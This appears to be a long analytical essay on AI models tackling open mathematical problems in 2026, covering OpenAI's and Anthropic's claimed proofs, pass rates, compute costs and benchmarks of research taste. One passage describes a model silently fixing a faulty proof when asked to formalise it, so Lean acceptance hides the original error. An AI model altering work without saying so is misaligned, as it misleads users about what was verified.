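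The rumour also makes the result harder to interpret. It concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had in fact solved the forced version of the Euler problem, as Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* explains. OpenAI recognises their priority on that problem. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, though it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Even if nothing leaked, OpenAI had heard that somebody had solved problems of this kind, which gave it reason to think that such an effort might be worth millions of dollars. The people who repeated the unit distance result had the same advantage.

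### Two different proofs of Navier–Stokes

The Lean version of the proof is about 230,000 lines long. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared it with OpenAI's paper and found that the arguments differ. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the derivatives of a function's inverse transform by derivatives of the function that are up to four orders higher. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs five extra orders, and its proof sums a different series. An estimate involving the fluid's pressure also has a different form in Lean and a substantially different proof.

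They give a school-level example of how this can happen. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model silently corrected the factorization and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the file might conclude that the original argument was right.

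Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Navier–Stokes theorem is true and do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

If so, the problem still counts as solved, but the solution no longer measures one model's ability. GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version and may have repaired or replaced parts of the argument. In that case, the certificate depends on both models' work and the extra 17 hours. The mismatch also makes the paper harder to learn from, because a reader who gets stuck on a lemma may not find the missing step in the Lean code.

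### What 372 in 4,000 counts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, citing the release's repository, reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%. With so many problems, chance would move this figure by less than one percentage point in either direction, but the figure depends heavily on what counts as a success.

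In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release and report that OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372 and a special case for another 27%. Of the 372, 42% have a complete Lean proof. The table converts these percentages to approximate shares of the 4,000 problems.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published family of results | 372 | 9.3% |
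| A claimed full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

The number of problems solved could also be higher than 234. Chip's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff selected the results they considered especially important, so the release may leave out correct solutions to minor problems.

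Leech and colleagues found apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in a second list, a ranking compiled by AI systems. That is 18%, twice the overall rate. This suggests that either OpenAI left out many of the model's solutions to minor problems, or the model solved important problems more often than minor ones. The second explanation would be surprising, because on Epoch AI's benchmarks models did far better on obscure conjectures than on famous ones.

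Only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) are counterexamples. Most of the results prove or disprove a general statement by a general argument, so they are less likely to have come from a lucky search than the unit distance counterexample, which Gowers could imagine being found that way.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In the reported statement, OpenAI described the successful runs but not how many agents received the same prompt. If OpenAI made five attempts at each problem and kept the best, 9.3% would estimate pass@5, and the rate for a single attempt would be lower. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants people to treat the single-agent claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

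### An earlier rate of 45%

Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with a 45% rate, which they attribute to an earlier OpenAI announcement. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports a September announcement that a model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems after less than a month of training. Neither account gives a denominator for the 45%, so the reason for the difference can only be inferred.

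The two rates most likely differ because they come from different lists of problems. If the 45% refers to the "more than 100" solutions, the September list had a little over 220 problems. If OpenAI later added 3,780 harder or less carefully chosen problems to make 4,000, the model would need to solve only 7.2% of the additions to reach a total of 372, and both rates would be correct. The standard of success may also have changed. For instance, one count may have included every proof that the model's developers believed, and the other only results that they considered worth publishing.

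The drop from 45% to 9% is therefore not evidence that the model got worse or that most of the September solutions failed. The 45% also can't be used as a pass rate for open problems in general, because pass rates vary so much from one list of problems to another, as Claude Fable 5's did on Epoch AI's two benchmarks.

### Three hours per result

OpenAI says the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive version of its chatbot. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. Because the average is per result, it presumably leaves out problems the model failed on.

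OpenAI's August release had the same limitation. It gave solutions to ten open problems that an early version of GPT-6 Astra had solved, and put the cost of the tokens at about $2,000. Willison (2026), who took this as the cost of each problem, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. In October OpenAI did at least publish the number of problems attempted, which allows a rough estimate of the pass rate.

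If OpenAI made one attempt at each of the 4,000 problems and failures cost as much as successes, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That comes to $1,100 to $10,800 for each family of results, or $1,700 to $17,100 for each claimed full solution. The true figures are probably higher, because failed attempts cost more than successful ones in every experiment with published costs so far. The next table compares this estimate with the Navier–Stokes effort.

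| | Navier–Stokes, September | Release of 6 October |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1 | about 4,000 |
| Agents on a solved problem | about 10,000 | usually 1 |
| Tokens for one success | 130 billion | 1 to 20 million |
| Estimated tokens, failures included | 130 billion | 4 to 80 billion |
| Estimated cost, failures included | $6.5 million | $0.4 to $4 million |

On these estimates, OpenAI spent more on one theorem than on all 4,000 problems. Nobody knows whether the cheap procedure could ever have solved Navier–Stokes, so price alone can't show that the large effort was a poor investment. One exception to the cheap procedure in the October release is a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues infer that this result took far more than three hours of computation. Another exception is a proof of the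 Hodge conjecture, also a Millennium problem, for one class of geometric objects.

There is no published data point between a few million tokens and 130 billion. OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes gives no success rate at any smaller budget, and Engadget notes that OpenAI gave no computation times for individual problems in its October results. The data for a curve probably exist, and OpenAI could draw one from the cost of each success, as Adamczewski did for OEIS Open. With 4,000 problems, it would be the largest such curve by far.

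### Errors in the October papers

OpenAI made its first corrections within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. The remaining 719 manuscripts still made up 372 families, so the withdrawals did not lower the count of results.

Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is 2.4%, but this figure depends on how much people had read in a day as well as on how many errors there were. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a closer check of eleven OpenAI preprints using OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing proofs, which found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, although the main conclusions survived revision. Liu and his collaborators promote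 OSVerify, so he has an interest in its success, but the experts' confirmation makes the finding more credible.

If the eleven papers were a random sample, up to 28% of the conclusions in the release could be wrong even though all eleven papers' conclusions have survived. They are not a random sample, because each claims progress on a central problem, and such papers probably get more attention before publication.

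Some of the results also depend on others. One paper argues that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, a version of a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900. Leech and colleagues note that its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by then. An error in either could invalidate this proof too.

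Lean removes most of this risk for the 42% of results with complete formal proofs, provided that the formal statements correctly express the theorems. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed this for the whole release. Some theorems are easier to check than others. The formal statement about the zeta function is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition in Lean's mathematical library, so a mistranslation would be easy to spot.

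### Three results with chosen reviewers

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, in mathematics, computer science and physics. The mathematical result is a proof of a 1991 conjecture by Christopher Sogge about how waves smooth out when averaged over time. The proof would also settle the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction, and the conjecture is that such a set must have the same dimension as the space containing it, even if its volume is zero. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case in 2025, and OpenAI had claimed a proof of the four-dimensional case on 6 October. OpenAI published the model's output for anyone to examine, but appointed no reviewers.

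The second result is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns logical formulas whose variables are either true or false. A formula with 100 variables has about 1.27 × 10^30 possible assignments. Known methods avoid trying them all, but the hypothesis holds that, in the worst case, the time needed to find a satisfying assignment must still grow exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers assume this to argue that other problems are hard. OpenAI says its algorithm beats this limit and also counts the satisfying assignments. The algorithm is still slower than any polynomial one, so it would not settle whether P equals NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly.

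Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October and that a Lean version existed a day later. OpenAI asked Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, to review the work with Ryan Williams of MIT. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the three wrote that their participation did not certify the result. They asked for all the raw data, and OpenAI agreed to publish it. No independent expert had validated the proof at the time of the announcement.

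The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, the set of equations behind three of the four known fundamental forces. Solving the Millennium problem requires proving that the theory exists as consistent mathematics and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claims to have proved only the first part, known as existence. It kept the 1,147-page proof private and gave it to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross.

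On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the physicists checked whether the formal statement in Lean matched the problem, then published about a million lines of Lean code. They "do not claim to fully understand" the prose version, which remained unpublished. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, calls the proof "a very important milestone". The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s, and Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. Witten knows of no similar starting point for the second part of the problem and guesses that a solution is far off.

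The three announcements add to the list of solved problems, but news coverage doesn't give the number of attempts or the amount of computation for any of them, so they provide no pass rates.

### What OpenAI disclosed

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel that OpenAI set up in September at the Institute for Advanced Study, had asked AI companies to publish results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computation behind each. OpenAI followed part of this advice on 6 October, publishing the number of problems, the average computation and, according to Leech and colleagues, the prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not name the model and that the panel did not endorse the findings.

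The missing prompts matter for the pass rate as well as for good scholarly practice, because even a small hint can make a search much shorter. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model had such hints for the remaining 362 families. After the August release, experts also told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A solution that combines recent published ideas still counts, but it may require less searching than the age of the problem suggests.

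A day before the announcement of 26 October, the advisory group also advised companies not to give selected people early access as private reviewers. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists its reasons, including unequal access, biased selection and the risk that a company uses the reviewers' reputation to gain credibility. The group asked instead for public repositories, Lean proofs, money for experts and information about how companies select their problems.

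At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, many mathematicians complained that the laboratories were not keeping their promises to be more open. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said the laboratories were doing only one part of the job. OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases and says it will pay for workshops and conferences on the results. Its repository keeps earlier versions of corrected papers, so outsiders can at least track how many claims change.

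### The claims of November

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, describes where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He published a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional proof.

The checking was unusually quick and thorough. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof a day later. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as the library defines it, and separate programs checked the proof. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Sutherland also checked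 the code on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, and Alpöge says his method also proves a generalised version. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award him its prize.

This result came from a collaboration between Alpöge and Claude, unlike most of October's, which came from autonomous runs. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) puts the collaboration at about six weeks. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he replaced that technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end,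 and he does not yet fully understand its part of the argument. These accounts don't give the cost or how many approaches failed first, so the result measures what an expert and a model can do together on an unknown budget.

On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a claimed proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any outside force, the case that OpenAI had left open. Liu reports that it comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but that as of November nobody had checked it independently and the numerical part of the proof was not public.

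Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP differs from VNP. Leslie Valiant posed this problem in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. The question is whether some formulas that are easy to define cannot be calculated efficiently. The determinant of a table of numbers, for example, is easy to calculate. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs, but nobody knows an efficient method for it. The proofs imply that there is none, at least among methods built from ordinary arithmetic.

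Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs of VP ≠ VNP both have Lean versions and that three independent programs accepted Anthropic's. According to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Anthropic published about six hours before OpenAI and acknowledged that no human mathematician had checked its proof. Two companies solving the same problem fits the pattern on OEIS Open, where different models mostly solved the same conjectures. The publication times don't show when either model found its proof, and neither report gives the number of attempts or the cost.

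OpenAI released nine more papers on 24 November. One claims to settle how fast it is possible to multiply two large square tables of numbers, a question open since 1969. The school method takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows. The paper claims that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25, which requires both a faster method and a proof that no method can do better. Another paper claims a faster version of the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. Root.cz reports that the main claims of both are in Lean, but it mentions no independent check, computation budget or number of attempts. A better exponent also doesn't guarantee a faster program, because the new method may be faster only on tables too large for any computer.

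The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the recent results matter a great deal. According to Root.cz, he writes in a blog post that he feels for the first time that a proof that P differs from NP may not be far away. Root.cz also reports that many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. If so, the models are producing tools that work on more than one problem, something Bloom had found missing from the unit distance disproof. Several of the November results would also not be independent successes, because a single idea may account for all of them.

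## Where extra compute helps less: results across other kinds of task

A forecast of when AI will automate research, or office work in general, covers many tasks that are unlike proving a theorem. The curves from mathematics are a good guide to those tasks only if extra compute helps there too. The widest comparison so far is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It found large gains from extra compute on some kinds of task and almost none on others.

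Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, attempted five benchmarks: FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems with known answers), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), HealthBench (medical conversations graded against physicians' criteria), and TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro (both software engineering). McFadyen and colleagues added earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks. Ten models had attempted 71 hacking exercises, and five had attempted a simulated 32-step attack.

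On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the harness confirmed only that it had saved each answer. In the other half, it was in effect a perfect checker, reporting whether each answer was right or, on HealthBench, the answer's score. An attempt ended early if a separate model judged at least three answers in a row to be equivalent.

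| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

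The average gains are hard to compare because the budgets grew by different factors, from 1.4 for TerminalBench to 625 for HealthBench. The last column therefore divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget. On that measure, TerminalBench looks more like FrontierMath than like HealthBench, and all six models were still improving on it at the 10-million-token cap. TerminalBench's figure of 9 is rough because it extrapolates from a small budget increase, but it is close to the ten points per tenfold increase on OEIS Open.

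HealthBench scores hardly changed, even with 625 times as many tokens. SWE-Bench Pro scores also rose little, although the benchmark's usual budget is so large that most of the improvement may come before that point. On the hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and on the simulated attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million.

The FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems, so each accounts for about 8 percentage points of the pass rate. Newer models may also have seen some of the problems in training.

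### Submitting again, with and without a checker

Letting a model submit further answers raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which gave full credit for one right answer even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where a patient given three different answers would not know which one to follow.

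The perfect checker made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmission added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 when it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on the other three benchmarks. Many of the exam questions have short answers, so a model told that its answer is wrong can rule it out and guess again. In real use, nobody could provide this feedback without already knowing the answer, but Lean can check a proof that nobody has seen.

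Without feedback, over 90% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended before the tokens ran out because the model kept giving the same answer. A flat curve may therefore mean that the model could not generate new ideas, or that the harness stopped it before it did. Meta's h1, which prompts the model to keep going, might have produced a different curve.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. At the largest budgets, the chance of at least one success was higher with ten attempts than with one, by 28 percentage points on HealthBench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, 6 on TerminalBench and 3 on each of the other two. These figures assume that somebody can pick out the best of the ten. The HealthBench gain is also less impressive than it looks, because an answer passed here if it scored above the median. A single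 attempt therefore passes about half the time, and the best of ten would pass more often even if the attempts differed only by luck.

Splitting the token budget across several attempts helps only when each attempt gets enough tokens to solve the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts began to outperform one at a total of about 219,000 tokens, while on FrontierMath this took 9 to 10 million. Three of the newer models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one even at 10 million tokens. In Meta's experiments with h1, one long attempt also used less compute than several short ones on most of the Erdős problems.

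### What newer models add

A newer model can improve a score by solving tasks that older models could not, by solving the same tasks more consistently, or by using fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model had solved it in at least two separate attempts.

Later models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out the simulated attack, and were more reliable on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four of the six, but not measurably on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. A newer model may look no more efficient because it solves harder tasks, which take more tokens. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis with only the tasks that every model could solve, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

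In Brown and colleagues' data, a weaker model could catch up with a stronger one by using more compute. But on FrontierMath, the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, stopped improving early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. A larger budget would not have closed the gap after that point, at least in this harness. The newest model in the main comparison dates from March 2026, so current models may well keep improving at budgets where the tested models stopped.

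### Recalling a date and solving a sudoku

More search helps when wrong answers are easy to recognise and reasoning can reach the right one. On No Priors, Noam Brown illustrated this with two extremes. A person who does not know when Abraham Lincoln was born and cannot look it up will do no better after a week than after five seconds. Models improve a little on such questions when given a short time to think, but then stop improving. Sudoku is the other extreme, because anyone can fill in numbers at random, check them against the rules and try again until they fit.

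Brown's sudoku method would eventually work, but it could take a very long time, because a puzzle with 50 empty squares can be filled in 9^50 ways, or about 5 × 10^47. Practical methods check each number as they go. If two 7s are in the same row, for example, one quick check rules out the enormous number of grids that contain both. Lean's error messages help a search for a proof in a similar way.

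McFadyen and colleagues tentatively explain their own results in a similar way. Search helps in hacking exercises because the model can try things and see what happens, and finding the hidden "flag" proves that it has succeeded. The model gets no such feedback on a medical answer. But being able to check an answer is not enough on its own. Software tests can check solutions to SWE-Bench Pro tasks, yet tokens beyond the usual budget barely helped.

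Brown's experience with poker is an example of the second condition failing. He asked models to improve the poker algorithms from his doctoral research, and step by step they made the code about 1,000 times faster. When he asked for a new algorithm better than his own or anyone else's, they couldn't produce one even with a lot of time. They didn't fail for lack of a checker, because poker researchers can test a new algorithm by measuring how much a perfect opponent would win against it. This was one expert's informal test in the first half of 2026, and Brown thought a more elaborate harness might eventually succeed.

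### Research without an answer key

AI research contains both kinds of work. Making a training program faster resembles speeding up the poker code, but choosing a question and deciding what evidence would answer it are much harder to score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested the second kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as conference submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a change in the kind of data a model is given.

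Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 for the model's tokens and separate credits for the compute its experiments used. The agents searched the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help, although nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But reviewers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one at 2 out of 6 and the other at 1.

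Neither agent used half of its token budget. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches within 14 hours, gave up on all of them and wrote a paper arguing that no such approach could work. The paper's reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents also had AI reviewers, and their own review tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, when they needed to redesign the experiments or start again. They could apparently recognise a bad paper without being able to write a good one. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

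Extra compute helped somewhat, since earlier trial runs with the model's reasoning switched off produced worse papers. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively conclude that more reasoning at each step might help further, but that more days or money would not. When they repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, the agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

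Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews and most of the working material so that others can judge the results.

OpenAI's figures come from everyday use. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI's agents had reached the level of a "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of those tasks might have succeeded anyway, so the figure doesn't show how often the help was essential. OpenAI adds that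 people still set its research priorities and that high-level planning is a minimal share of what the agents write.

OpenAI's next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would take over some of that planning. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

Agents do better when a research project comes with a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks measured each kind, and the agents' best methods reduced these behaviours significantly.

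### Does research taste improve with newer models?

Researchers use "taste" to mean judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Brown said in June that models were still bad at this but got better with every release. He would not be surprised if taste suddenly became good enough to be useful, as he thinks happened with coding and mathematics. If he is right, the failures Kirgis and colleagues found may not last.

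In several tests published since then, models judge ideas before anyone knows how they will turn out. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models saw 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and had to pick the one that experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing, though both are strong on other tests. The margin of error is about ten points, which is too wide to show much about progress from one model to the next. The models are also scored against expert opinion, and the experts themselves often disagreed until they had discussed the proposals.

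Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, went further and ran the experiments. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, usually in sets of five, and ranked each set. AI judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. A model's first choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better guide than the experiment the model had written first. Using a team of agents instead of one raised the average cost from $15 to $24 per set of proposals without a clear overall improvement in quality.

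*IdeaTaste* (2026) reports similar results. It compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote based on the literature up to 2025, with papers from 2026. The proposals matched the tasks and general methods that each field went on to use, but rarely the specific approaches. In blind reviews, experts gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that the models' different approaches were not generally better than the ones people chose.

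The strongest evidence for Brown's view comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave models eight AI research problems and let them design one experiment after another, while a separate agent wrote and ran the code. Human experts worked under the same conditions. *TasteVal* measured how much computing time each model and expert needed for their experiments to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

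The final scores improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved more in how quickly they reach a good result than in how good their best result is. The test also does not measure part of what researchers mean by taste, because the models did not choose the problems.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented component in any of the 540 model solutions they classified, or in the human experts' solutions. About 72% of the experts' solutions combined known methods, 20% followed a standard recipe and 8% modified an existing method. Matching an expert's score on these problems evidently doesn't require invention, so the results can't show whether models are getting better at it, and they don't confirm Brown's experience with poker.

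To test whether more thinking improves taste, researchers made Claude Opus 5 keep reasoning between experiments, usually until it had written at least 200,000 tokens. This cost 53% more, and the model's efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, about as much as 1.4 months of progress on the recent trend. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no improvement.

On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also removed the checker, so the models no longer saw their scores or learned how the scoring worked. Opus 5 became about half as efficient and the older Claude Opus 4.5 fell by slightly more, although with only four problems neither drop was statistically significant. Opus 5's advantage did not depend on having a checker, since it was eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with scores visible and about nine times as efficient with scores hidden. Both models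 nearly always built their own test sets to replace the missing scores, but Opus 4.5's often predicted the real results poorly.

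## What the cases show about the pace of progress

Published pass rates on open problems run from 0% to more than 80%. The table shows how differently developers and evaluators arrived at them.

| Case | Who chose the problems, and when | Budget per attempt | Attempts per problem | Rate | Compute varied with the model held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | OpenAI, after its model had solved it | Not published | Not published | About half of attempts at the largest budget | Yes |
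| AlphaProof Nexus | Volunteers who translated conjectures into Lean, before the run | 3,000 episodes | 1 | 9 of 353 statements (2.5%) | No |
| h1, five Erdős problems | Google DeepMind, after its agent had solved them | Varied by running time | 16 | 82.5% of attempts | Yes |
| h1, open targets | Meta, before the run | Total cost not reported | 1 | 8 of 236 (3.4%) | No |
| OEIS Open | Gemini, before the run | $50, or $200 on a subset | 1 | 22–30%, or 29–44% on the subset | Yes, within each attempt |
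| FrontierMath Erdős | Thomas Bloom, in August 2026, before the run | $300 | 1 | 0–3% | Only in later, unsystematic attempts |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, partly during the effort | 130 billion tokens in all | 1 joint effort | None | No |
| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI, method not published | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Not published | 372 of about 4,000 (9.3%), as claimed | No |

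The two rates of about one half or more come from problems that people selected after a model had solved them. On every other list except OEIS Open, whose conjectures are mostly obscure, the rate stayed below 10%. But measuring the pace of progress takes at least two rates, obtained under conditions that differ in only one respect.

### Longer attempts, more attempts and newer models

A pass rate can rise because each attempt runs longer, because a developer makes more attempts, or because the model is newer. Only the gain from newer models is by itself a trend over time. Anyone with enough money can run longer attempts or more of them today, and those gains become a trend only if budgets keep growing every year.

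Moalla and colleagues most cleanly separate the effect of longer attempts from the effect of more attempts. For each of their six Erdős problems, they kept the model and the number of parallel attempts fixed and charted the pass rate as they extended the time limit. A separate line shows what more attempts add once every attempt has its full time. OpenAI's unit distance chart shows the effect of test-time compute on one problem.

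The curves for OEIS Open also show the effect of longer attempts, although an agent that knows its budget may work differently when that budget is smaller. METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, considers it unclear how much this matters in practice (METR, 2026).

To isolate the effect of a newer model, an evaluator has to keep the problems, the harness and the budget the same. FrontierMath Erdős did this with five models, and only the newest, GPT-6 Astra, resolved any of the problems. The OEIS Open subset and h1's test on 100 known theorems also compared models this way. These tests show that newer models do better, but the main models in them came out between February and September 2026, which is much too short a period to show how fast pass rates will rise over several years.

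The three sources are easy to mix up. Astra scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, and 25% of the benchmark's problems had solutions by late October. The difference is not an eightfold rise in a pass rate, because the 25% comes from an online list that includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost.

Comparing models at different thinking times can also hide progress. On No Priors, Noam Brown said that GPT-5.5 had looked only a few points better than GPT-5.4 on some benchmarks, so people at first doubted it was a substantial improvement. But at the highest settings, GPT-5.4 thinks for much longer than GPT-5.5, and at equal thinking time the gap was large. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* therefore calls for evaluators to publish curves of performance against compute instead of single scores.

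### Why a curve cannot simply be extended

On OEIS Open, the share of conjectures resolved rose by about ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in spending. Adamczewski estimates from the random subset that the best models would resolve about 216 of the 492 conjectures at $200 each, and he expects larger budgets to add more. If the trend continued from there, the share would reach 100% at about $80 million per conjecture, so the trend must level off by that point at the latest.

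The curve may bend much earlier. If some conjectures need an idea that the model never finds, or if their proofs depend on theory that it can't rebuild in Lean, the share solved will level off below 100%. Up to 44%, a curve that levels off at 55% can look as straight as one that levels off at 95%.

Brown suggests measuring performance at affordable budgets and extrapolating the trend to larger ones, but says there has been little research on this. The only sure way to check a projection of what a model can do with six months of work is to run it for six months, and Brown says OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months. As a result, he says, nobody knows how far the current models could go.

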